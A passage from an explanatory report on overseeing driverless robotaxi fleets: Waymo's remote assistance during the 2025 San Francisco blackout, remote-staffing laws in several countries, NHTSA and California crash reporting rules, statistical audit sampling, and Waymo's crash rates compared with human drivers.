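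The regional setting removes one known cause of correlated requests. It would not necessarily help after an earthquake, when vehicles might meet debris, closed roads and diverted traffic as well as dark signals. A large emergency can also limit the company's ability to recover its vehicles. The December power cut hit Waymo's own facilities, which is why the company had started calling vehicles back to its depots at about 3 pm. The setting also makes monitoring harder. When vehicles cross dark junctions without asking, no agent checks the decision, and an ADS that misjudges a junction may leave no request that would reveal the problem.

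In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that the event was foreseeable because California often loses power. In the same article, the safety researcher Phil Koopman recommended mock disaster drills with city officials present. A drill would let the city test the company's response to a surge in requests before the next emergency, without knowing its normal rate of requests.

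On 9 January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to tell the CPUC how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the number of stops three weeks later, after a judge asked for it in writing, but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. At the city's hearing on 2 March, it still would not say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

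### What people can attend to

Event-driven assistance avoids relying on people to watch continuously for rare events, which they become worse at noticing over time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened every few minutes. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in later ones. Someone watching a robotaxi would have a less monotonous view but would wait far longer for anything to go wrong.

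A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed the same weakness on a public road. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. The safety driver behind the wheel, whose only job was to watch that one car, was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the automated driving system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

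The NTSB also criticised Uber. The company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked its recordings of what they were doing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

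Remote agents who wait for requests have a different difficulty, because they haven't seen what led up to each scene. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how quickly people can make sense of a new traffic scene. They showed 34 participants animated scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and judge their relative speeds. Placement improved with viewing time until about 7 to 12 seconds, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

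An agent deciding whether a stationary car can pass a parked van may need to know only the layout of the road. An agent advising a car to merge into moving traffic must also judge the traffic's speed, which may take more than a few seconds. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time. If managers give too much weight to handling time, agents may answer before they have understood the scene.

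In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how well people could supervise several vehicles at once. In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight while handling other tasks. Performance and situation awareness fell markedly at 16 missiles. The researchers proposed that performance declines once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

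The limit of 16 missiles does not carry over to robotaxis, because Waymo's agents take one request at a time. The 70% threshold is a more useful guide, though still a rough one. For a team of 70, it means 49 busy agents on average. In the table's lightest case, the team would reach that level if requests rose by only about 30%, well before the queue broke down.

Shifts and breaks also affect capacity. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, whereas Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. At Waymo, a tired agent can log out and the system passes new requests to others. This protects individual agents on a normal day, but during a surge it leaves fewer people to handle the queue when the work is most tiring.

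### What the law requires

Governments can regulate the number of remote staff, their qualifications or the speed of their response. National trial guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. The comparison is not exact, because Chinese safety officers are supposed to monitor vehicles and intervene, while Waymo's agents only answer requests.

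A ratio is easy for an inspector to check, and it guarantees some spare capacity. But it becomes costly as vehicles improve, since a company must keep hiring even if requests become rare. It also doesn't protect against every failure that affects many vehicles at once. The guidelines were already in place when Apollo Go vehicles stalled across Wuhan in March 2026. If every car in a fleet stops at once, an officer with three vehicles still has to deal with them one after another.

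Germany places more emphasis on qualifications. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor who can deactivate a vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that the ADS proposes, but who does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence. An engineer may understand a fault better than other agents would, but can still answer only one request at a time.

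Since 2023, Japan's road traffic law has required the operator of a Level 4 service to appoint a supervisor, who may sit in the vehicle or at a remote site. In the first such service, in the town of Eiheiji, one person supervised up to three slow-moving carts. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator for vehicles that travel without a responsible person on board, and leaves the detailed duties to later regulations.

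Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be aware of the vehicle's situation. The dispatcher who waited 53 minutes in December 2025 waited 106 times as long as this rule allows. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that when emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles, companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.

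The state also requires remote assistants to have training and a valid driving licence. A foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep using its centres in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence does not show that someone knows American road rules. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local rules and retrains all agents every six months.

A city can easily test the 30-second rule by calling the number. But the rule applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from vehicles. A company could answer every dispatcher on time while hundreds of its cars waited for a remote agent at junctions where the traffic lights had failed.

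## What must companies report, and what stays outside the reports?

A regulator that cannot watch a fleet can require the company to report certain events. The main such rule in the United States is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. Before then, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency had few sources of timely crash information, and they varied by manufacturer. The order covers only crashes, so an operator does not have to report under it when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine or drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything.

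### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with a copy. In 2026 there were 106 such companies, including carmakers, suppliers of driving software and fleet operators. Private owners and unlisted companies have no duty to report.

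For reporting purposes, a crash is an impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle does not have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a parked car, the robotaxi has contributed to an impact, so its operator must treat the event as a crash. There is no crash if the driver behind stops in time, and a passenger hurt by the braking alone would also seem to fall outside the definition, because no vehicle has hit anything.

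Companies must report a crash only if the ADS was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed control to a person just before the impact. This matters for driver assistance and for test vehicles with a safety driver, but makes little difference for a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, because its ADS is engaged for the whole trip.

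The deadline depends on how serious the crash is. A company has five calendar days to report an ADS crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user". The injured person may have been in the robotaxi or in another car. The same criteria apply to Level 2 driver assistance, except that a tow alone does not count.

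Companies must report less serious ADS crashes by the 15th of the month after they learn of them. These include any crash with expected property damage above $1,000. Crashes with less damage count only if the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. A company that learns of a minor crash on 1 July therefore has 45 days to report it, while one that learns of it on 31 July has 15. Companies do not have to report Level 2 crashes of this kind.

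Both deadlines run from the day the company receives "notice", which may be long after the crash. Notice can come from any source, such as vehicle data, a customer's complaint or a news story, and the company cannot wait to verify the claim before the deadline starts running. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

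### How the order changed in 2025 and survived 2026

In late 2024, Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order because it required "excessive" data, according to a Reuters report described in Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. NHTSA instead kept the order but loosened it. It replaced the one-day deadline with the five-day one, shortened the form, introduced the damage threshold, and stopped requiring scheduled updates when there was nothing new to report. The agency expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

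Some of the reports that NHTSA no longer requires were useful. Companies previously had to file a report every month, even if they had no crashes. That requirement is gone, so when a company files nothing, NHTSA cannot tell whether it had no crashes or forgot to report them. NHTSA also no longer expects a carmaker and a software developer to report the same crash separately unless they have materially different information. The agency found that duplicate reports added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion. But separate accounts could also reveal that one company had left something out.

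The damage threshold may also keep some useful evidence out of the reports. Before June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash. Now they can leave out a crash in which another vehicle hits theirs and causes less than $1,000 of damage, if nobody goes to hospital and none of the other serious criteria applies. The other driver is probably at fault in most such crashes, but unnecessary braking by the driverless vehicle can also cause rear-end collisions. The California State Assembly paper cites a finding that these made up 58% of the driverless and test-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. If a robotaxi stops for no good reason and the car behind taps its bumper, NHTSA may not hear about it if the damage is below $1,000.

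A federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to collect information like this. In March 2026, as a three-year approval was running out, NHTSA invited comments on an extension. By May it was asking for a "reinstatement" instead, which suggests the approval had lapsed. Under US law, people do not have to respond to a federal information request that lacks a valid OMB number, so a company might have had grounds to stop reporting during any gap. NHTSA's public files nevertheless contain data up to 15 May 2026.

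Companies must report under NHTSA's 2025 order until 24 April 2028, unless the agency acts earlier. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists the five measures that NHTSA announced on 30 July, and none of them is a newer order.

### Too little reporting or too much?

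NHTSA received 14 comments on its plans, and most supported keeping the order. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, wanted a stronger order. It objected that companies can hide their crash descriptions from the public and have to report only what they happen to learn.

Its example of the second problem is Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to send crash data. So it learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Consumer Reports argued that a company with the technical means to monitor its vehicles should have a duty to identify crashes.

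The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the car industry, proposed reducing reporting by ending Level 2 reports, exempting ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and shortening the engagement window from 30 seconds to five. It also argued that NHTSA had underestimated the work involved, because manufacturers must review every crash they hear about to find the few they must report. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under older federal rules.

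That argument is strongest for driver assistance, which manufacturers have put into millions of privately owned cars. A robotaxi company owns or controls its fleet, and its vehicles record most crashes in detail. NHTSA expects ADS reports to take 67 companies a total of about 11,100 hours a year. At its estimated labour cost of $126 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, or $21,000 per company. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, a company running thousands of robotaxis can afford it.

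The five-second window comes from a UN regulation on driver assistance, so it is of little help in deciding what driverless fleets should report. But it would affect test vehicles. If a safety driver took control ten seconds before a crash, the company would have to report the crash under the present rule but not under the Alliance's.

NHTSA rejected most proposals to expand or narrow reporting. It kept the 30-second window partly to keep new reports comparable with old ones, although its damage threshold had already made minor crashes harder to compare. It declined to require reports of near misses or mileage because they would create extra work for companies, and it described the order as an early-warning system rather than a way to compare companies.

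### What California added in April 2026

Previously, the DMV required crash reports only from companies operating under a testing permit. Waymo's commercial service operated under a deployment permit, which did not require them, although the DMV received crash reports anyway. Under the new rules, companies must send the DMV crash reports in the federal format under every type of permit. This requirement would still apply if NHTSA abolished its own order.

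The DMV also dropped its best-known statistic, the disengagement count. A disengagement occurred when the ADS detected a failure and switched off, or when a test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists and companies often divided test miles by disengagements and used the result to rank the technology.

The result depended heavily on the test driver and the route. A cautious driver who took over whenever a child approached the kerb could add to the count, while one who waited to see whether the car would stop might add nothing. A company could improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban roads, or by encouraging drivers to intervene later, which made testing more dangerous. The count left out any ADS mistake that the test driver did not notice. The reporting duty applied only to testing, so the figures did not cover paying passengers' trips.

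The new reports cover immobilisations, system failures, hard braking and miles travelled. For each immobilisation, the company must report the road's speed limit, what it tried before a person moved the vehicle, and whether the vehicle stood on rail tracks. It must also report whether several of its vehicles stopped at once, which would help the DMV distinguish one broken car from a fleet-wide failure such as the one during the San Francisco blackout.

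Even so, the definition would exclude most of Waymo's 1,593 stops during that blackout, because it covers only vehicles that a person has to retrieve or drive away. Fewer than 4% of the stops ended that way, so the company would have had to report only about 60 immobilisations under the 2026 rules. A vehicle that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives itself away is not legally immobilised.

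The rule on system failures has a similar gap. According to the Assembly paper, a company must report each time a test driver took over because of a malfunction. This doesn't cover vehicles without a test driver. It also doesn't cover mistakes made without a malfunction, such as when an ADS works as designed but misreads a closed lane.

Companies must report hard braking only for vehicles operating under a testing permit. They do not have to report it on commercial passenger trips, even though it can injure passengers and following drivers on those trips too.

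The mileage reports may prove more useful, because the DMV can compare them with California's crashes and immobilisations. The CPUC collects different exposure data. It requires companies that carry passengers to file quarterly reports on their trips, including where each trip begins and ends and how far the vehicles travel with and without passengers.

The choice between the two denominators affects the crash rate. Waymo's vehicles drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, but carried passengers for 32.3 million of them. The same crashes would therefore produce a rate per passenger mile 1.9 times the rate per vehicle mile. The vehicle-mile rate makes more sense for measuring harm to pedestrians, because robotaxis can also hit people when driving without passengers.

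| Event or activity | When the company reports it | Denominator | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious ADS crash, to NHTSA | Within five calendar days of notice | None | A file updated monthly, with possible redactions |
| Less serious ADS crash, to NHTSA | By the 15th of the month after notice | None | The same file |
| Immobilisation, to the California DMV | In routine reports | Miles travelled | What the DMV releases |
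| Hard braking in testing, to the California DMV | In routine reports | Miles travelled | What the DMV releases |
| Passenger trips, to the CPUC | Quarterly | Trips and miles | Public versions, with possible redactions |

California's additional reporting requirements may not last. NHTSA wants to replace differing state rules with a national framework, and the Alliance has asked for a federal database that would bar states and cities from requiring their own reports. If Congress agreed to that bar and required only the reports covered by the present crash order, no authority would routinely receive reports of immobilised vehicles.

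### Four events and who hears about them

Suppose a robotaxi in San Francisco knocks down a cyclist, who goes to hospital. The police and ambulance crew know at once. The company reports the crash to NHTSA within five days of learning about it, and the DMV receives a report in the same format. The public can find the crash in NHTSA's next monthly release, though without the exact date. The reporting system works best for events like this one, which leave a victim and usually a lot of sensor data.

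If a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine without touching it, the company does not have to file a crash report with NHTSA. The fire crew can call the company, which must answer within 30 seconds. If someone has to drive the robotaxi away, the company must report the immobilisation to the DMV and state that it blocked an emergency vehicle. If a remote assistant gets it moving after five minutes, the company has no immobilisation to report, and the DMV may learn of the delay only from the fire department or through a police notice.

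NHTSA can still discover such cases by other means. Mondaq describes a letter of 8 July 2026 in which the agency told developers it had identified "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Some had driven into emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances. The agency can investigate events outside its crash order, but only if it learns of them.

If a driverless vehicle illegally passes a stopped school bus but hits nobody, the authorities may never find out, because the vehicle has neither crashed nor been immobilised. A police officer who sees it can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must forward to the DMV. The bus driver might complain, or a camera on the bus might record the vehicle. Otherwise, the company would have to find the error itself. If it concludes that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA, and the public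 may then read about the events in a recall filing, as happened with Waymo vehicles that drove into freeway construction zones.

A hard brake that harms no one is even less likely to appear in public records. During testing, the company must report it to the DMV if it is severe enough and happens on a faster road. The company has no such duty on commercial trips, so unless the passenger complains, only the company knows. Ten thousand unnecessary hard brakes could reveal a fault before it causes an injury, even if one alone may not deserve a regulator's time.

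Outside California, the federal rules on all four events are the same, but the DMV's and CPUC's reporting rules do not apply.

### What is missing from the published figures

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automated driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. NHTSA withholds these details while its chief counsel considers a properly filed request. An outside researcher can see, for example, that a robotaxi hit a fixed object at a certain speed, but not why. Without the software version, the researcher cannot tell whether similar crashes continued after an update.

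EVXL found that Tesla withheld its narratives of robotaxi collisions while Waymo and Zoox published theirs. All three companies run similar services under the same order, so probably not every detail of a collision on a public street is a trade secret. Consumer Reports has a good case for a strong presumption in favour of publishing the narratives.

NHTSA can read the full reports, so redaction does not prevent a federal investigation. But the agency says the law forbids it from sharing the confidential parts, even with state governments. A state without its own reporting rule sees only the public version. NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number to protect privacy, which makes it harder for a city to match a federal report with its own police records.

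The lack of fleet size and mileage figures affects NHTSA as well as the public, because companies do not have to include them in crash reports. Suppose one company has 200 crashes in 50 million miles and another has ten in 500,000 miles. The first company's crash rate is four per million miles and the second's is 20, but without the mileage, the first looks 20 times worse.

The Assembly paper counts 1,352 driverless and test-vehicle crashes in California since 2021, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These totals do not show that California's streets are more dangerous for robotaxis, because most testing has taken place there. The federal crash data also lack mileage, so EVXL had to get that figure elsewhere to estimate that Tesla had one crash every 57,000 miles in Austin. NHTSA can demand mileage in an investigation, but only after deciding which company to investigate.

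Even accurate mileage is too crude a measure for some errors. To judge how often robotaxis illegally pass school buses, a regulator needs to know how many stopped school buses the robotaxis encountered. Ten violations would be alarming in 100 encounters but a much smaller problem in a million. A company that drives mostly at night may encounter almost no school buses, so its violation rate per mile would look excellent regardless of its software.

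Better monitoring can also make a company look worse, because the company detects and reports more crashes. By late 2024, Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes, mostly involving driver assistance, and accounted for 40 of the 45 reported fatal crashes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, noted that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance and collects more real-time crash data than its competitors. NHTSA warns against treating the reports as a representative sample of crashes.

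A company that has the data may still report it late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because it had reported many crashes several months after they happened. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Until the late reports came in, the public crash figures would have been too low.

Robotaxi companies are less likely than Ford to miss a fatal crash, because their vehicles transmit data and their passengers can call for help. A light contact with a cyclist's handlebar is easier to miss. If no trigger fires and the cyclist rides away, the company has no notice of the contact and no duty to report it. If the cyclist complains a month later, the five-day reporting period would start then, but the company may already have deleted the detailed recording.

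### Reporting rules in other countries

The European Union's regulation on automated driving systems, in force since September 2022, requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities. The reports cover more than crashes. They must also include cases where a vehicle drives outside its operational design domain or fails to reach a minimal risk condition. Manufacturers have a month to report problems that they need to remedy, and must also report regularly on their vehicles' overall performance. An authority could therefore learn of a dangerous failure in which nobody was hurt. Europe still has few driverless fleets in commercial service, so it is too early to say how well manufacturers apply these broad categories.

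A planned UN regulation would spread a similar system to other countries. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. New UN regulations enter into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind any country before the end of 2026.

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but has not finished the detailed regulations needed to implement it, so it is not yet known exactly which events operators will have to report, or how quickly. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share safety data, and it requires ministers to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. The government aims to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027.

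China requires more live data than the United States. Its 2021 national rules for road tests and demonstration services require vehicles to transmit their position, speed and control mode in real time. The vehicles must also store more detailed data from at least 90 seconds before an accident or failure. If an accident causes death or serious injury, the company must report it to local authorities within 24 hours. Since January 2026, a national standard has required data recorders in new types of automated vehicle.

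A live feed of positions should let an official notice within minutes that dozens of robotaxis have stopped, without waiting for a report. It would not show that a moving robotaxi had failed to recognise a school bus. The feed also does little for the public if the authorities don't share it.

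## How much can a regulator learn from a random sample of trips?

Compulsory reports cover only events that somebody has noticed. To look for the others, a regulator could audit trips at random, reviewing their recordings whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong. Because every trip has a known chance of selection, the regulator can also estimate from the results how often failures happen on the trips it did not review.

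### The chance of finding at least one failure

If a failure happens on a proportion p of trips, the chance that a randomly chosen trip is free of it is 1 − p. The chance that all n trips in a sample are free of it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, roughly as many as Waymo's, and illegally passes a stopped school bus on one trip in 100,000, or about five times a week. A regulator that reviews a random 1% of trips would check 5,000 a week and have only about a 5% chance of seeing a violation in any given week. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need to review about 300,000 trips, which would take 60 weeks. The fleet would commit about 300 violations in that time.

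| Failure rate | Failures per week | Chance that a weekly sample of 5,000 trips contains one | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 500 | 99% | Under a week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 39% | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 5% | 60 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One every two weeks | 0.5% | 11.5 years |

Waymo's recall documents include 11 closed-lane incidents. A regulator that reviewed a random 1% of Waymo's trips from the weeks when they happened would have had about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them.

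Reviewers will also overlook some failures in the trips they watch. If they recognise only 80%, the regulator needs 375,000 trips instead of 300,000. If a trip takes 20 minutes to watch, 5,000 trips a week would occupy about 48 full-time reviewers. A random audit of this size is affordable, but it is only good at finding common failures.

### Sampling where failures are likely

A regulator can do much better if it knows where to look. Suppose all the school-bus violations happen on the 2,500 trips a week that meet a stopped school bus. The failure rate among those trips is one in 500, so a random 1,500 of them gives about a 95% chance of finding a violation. The same number of trips from the whole fleet would give 1.5%. (The 95% allows for the number of violations varying from week to week. In a week with exactly five, the chance is 99%, because the sample covers 60% of the trips concerned.)

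Reviewers would also have less to watch. If each encounter with a bus lasts two minutes, 1,500 encounters take 50 hours to watch, which two people could do in less than a week.

Identifying the 2,500 trips is the difficult part. If the regulator searches the company's logs for school buses, it will miss any bus that the ADS failed to recognise, and those encounters may be the most dangerous. It would do better to match the vehicles' positions against location records from the school buses. Companies can use automatic triggers to select events, but a trigger that depends on the ADS recognising the bus will miss the same buses.

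### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

In stratified sampling, the regulator divides trips into groups, or strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. It can then review a large share of the risky trips and a small share of the rest. In the example, it might review 1,500 of the 2,500 school-bus trips and 3,500 of the other 497,500.

If reviewers find three violations in the 5,000 sampled trips, all in the school-bus group, the raw rate is 60 per 100,000. This is 60 times too high, because the regulator chose trips likely to contain violations. To correct it, the regulator weights each trip by one divided by its chance of selection. A school-bus trip had a 60% chance, so it counts as 1.67 trips, and the three violations count as five. Five violations in 500,000 trips is one per 100,000, which is the true rate.

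The same method works if the regulator gives trips different chances of selection, such as a higher chance at night or in a newly opened area. But every trip must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for trips that could never have been chosen.

Large weights also make an estimate unstable. Each reviewed trip in the ordinary group counts as 142 trips, so if reviewers found one failure there, the estimate for the whole fleet would rise from five failures a week to 147. The regulator should treat such a result as a reason to review more trips of that kind rather than as a reliable estimate.

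Even so, the regulator should keep sampling ordinary trips, because it can target only the failures it has thought of. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* mentions a recall of more than 3,000 Waymo vehicles over a software fault that led some of them to drive into standing water. An auditor who reviewed only trips involving school buses and roadworks would not have looked for that. If the regulator sampled 3,500 ordinary trips a week, it would have a 97% chance of catching a failure within the first week if the failure affected one trip in 1,000. If the failure affected one trip in 10,000, the regulator would need about nine weeks to have a 95% chance of catching it.

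### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers find no failures in a random sample of n trips, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were 3/n, a sample of n trips would contain no failures only about 5% of the time.

If a week's sample of 5,000 trips contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 60 per 100,000 trips. A fleet making 500,000 trips a week could therefore have up to 300 failures a week while its operator truthfully advertises "no violations found in 5,000 audited trips." After a year of weekly samples with no failures, the bound falls to about six failures a week.

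When reviewers do find failures, the regulator can use a Poisson interval, which gives the range of underlying failure rates that fit the number found. If they find three in 300,000 trips, the best estimate is one per 100,000, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.9 per 100,000, which is equivalent to one to 15 failures a week in the whole fleet. The interval narrows slowly as reviewers check more trips, because its width relative to the estimate depends on the number of failures found and not directly on the number of trips.

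A regulator will want to check its results every week, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level is designed for a single look at the data. If the regulator repeats the test as results accumulate, the risk rises to roughly 25% after 20 looks.

Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, let a regulator check the results repeatedly as they accumulate. Suppose the regulator would tolerate one failure per 100,000 trips but not five. It keeps a running score, starting at 1, of how much better the higher rate explains the results than the lower one. With 5,000 trips a week, it multiplies the score by 0.82 each week and by five for each failure. If the score reaches 19, the regulator acts against the company. If it falls to 1/19, the regulator accepts that the rate is tolerable. Either decision has about a 5%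 risk of error.

Under this rule, the regulator can accept the fleet after 15 clean weeks, or act after three failures within nine weeks. It can check the score as often as it likes, and it can intervene against a dangerous fleet without waiting for a fixed 60-week trial to end.

### How many miles are enough?

The rule of three also applies to miles and crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless vehicles would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

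Some deaths are likely over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before putting vehicles on the market.

Fleets have since grown much larger. In early 2026, Waymo was driving over four million miles a week. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in about 69 weeks, but 8.8 billion miles would still take 42 years. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put the US death rate at 1.12 per 100 million miles for the first half of the year, which lowers the required distance from 275 million miles to about 268 million.

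Waymo has therefore driven far enough, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes the crash, which happened in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed a person in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 420 million miles.

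The calculation also ignores everything known about a vehicle except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it goes on the road. Its author and colleagues instead calculate how much safe driving adds to that confidence. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove, and that the result depended heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

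### What Waymo's crash record establishes

Companies must report every qualifying crash, so researchers can count serious crashes instead of estimating the number from a random audit. They also need mileage to calculate a crash rate, and Waymo is the only large US operator that publishes enough mileage data for this. Waymo compares its record with estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The figures below cover 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. The last column is calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

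| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 66 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 156 |

The evidence is strongest for injuries of any severity and for airbag deployments, because Waymo has had enough of these crashes for a fairly precise estimate. It has had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with the 50 it would have had at the human rate. If that benchmark is right, a Poisson interval puts the reduction between 83% and 99%. The reduction is large, but a few more serious crashes would change the percentage noticeably.

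Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The record is only beginning to be informative about deaths alone. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 270 million miles at their rate on surface streets in four of Waymo's cities. If Waymo were no safer than those drivers, it would have a 2% chance of at most one fatal crash, but a 16% chance of three or fewer.

Waymo reports its latest totals itself, but its method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) examined 56.7 million miles and found significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmarks in all three categories. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (interval 87% to 99%).

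An independent analysis reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and excluded the 78% of crashes that they judged a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

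The results are much less certain in smaller groups. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on very few crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. With a longer record, Waymo now reports 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

Teoh and colleagues had to judge for themselves which crashes were reportable, but they compared their judgements with signs of police involvement in the federal data. Such signs appeared in 16% of the crashes they had excluded. Their percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, compared with the 159 they counted as reportable. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64% below the human rate.

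### Objections to the human benchmark

Human drivers do not report every crash. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. The estimate is national, so it may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo does not adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to the company.

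Location makes an even bigger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap is probably geographic, because Waymo gives more weight to the areas where it drives most, while IIHS uses the wider urban area. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so the IIHS comparison may be unfair to Waymo. But Waymo's benchmark depends more on modelling, and the size of the gap is a good reason not to treat the 90% reduction it reports in San Francisco as exact, although IIHS also found about 76% fewer injury crashes there.

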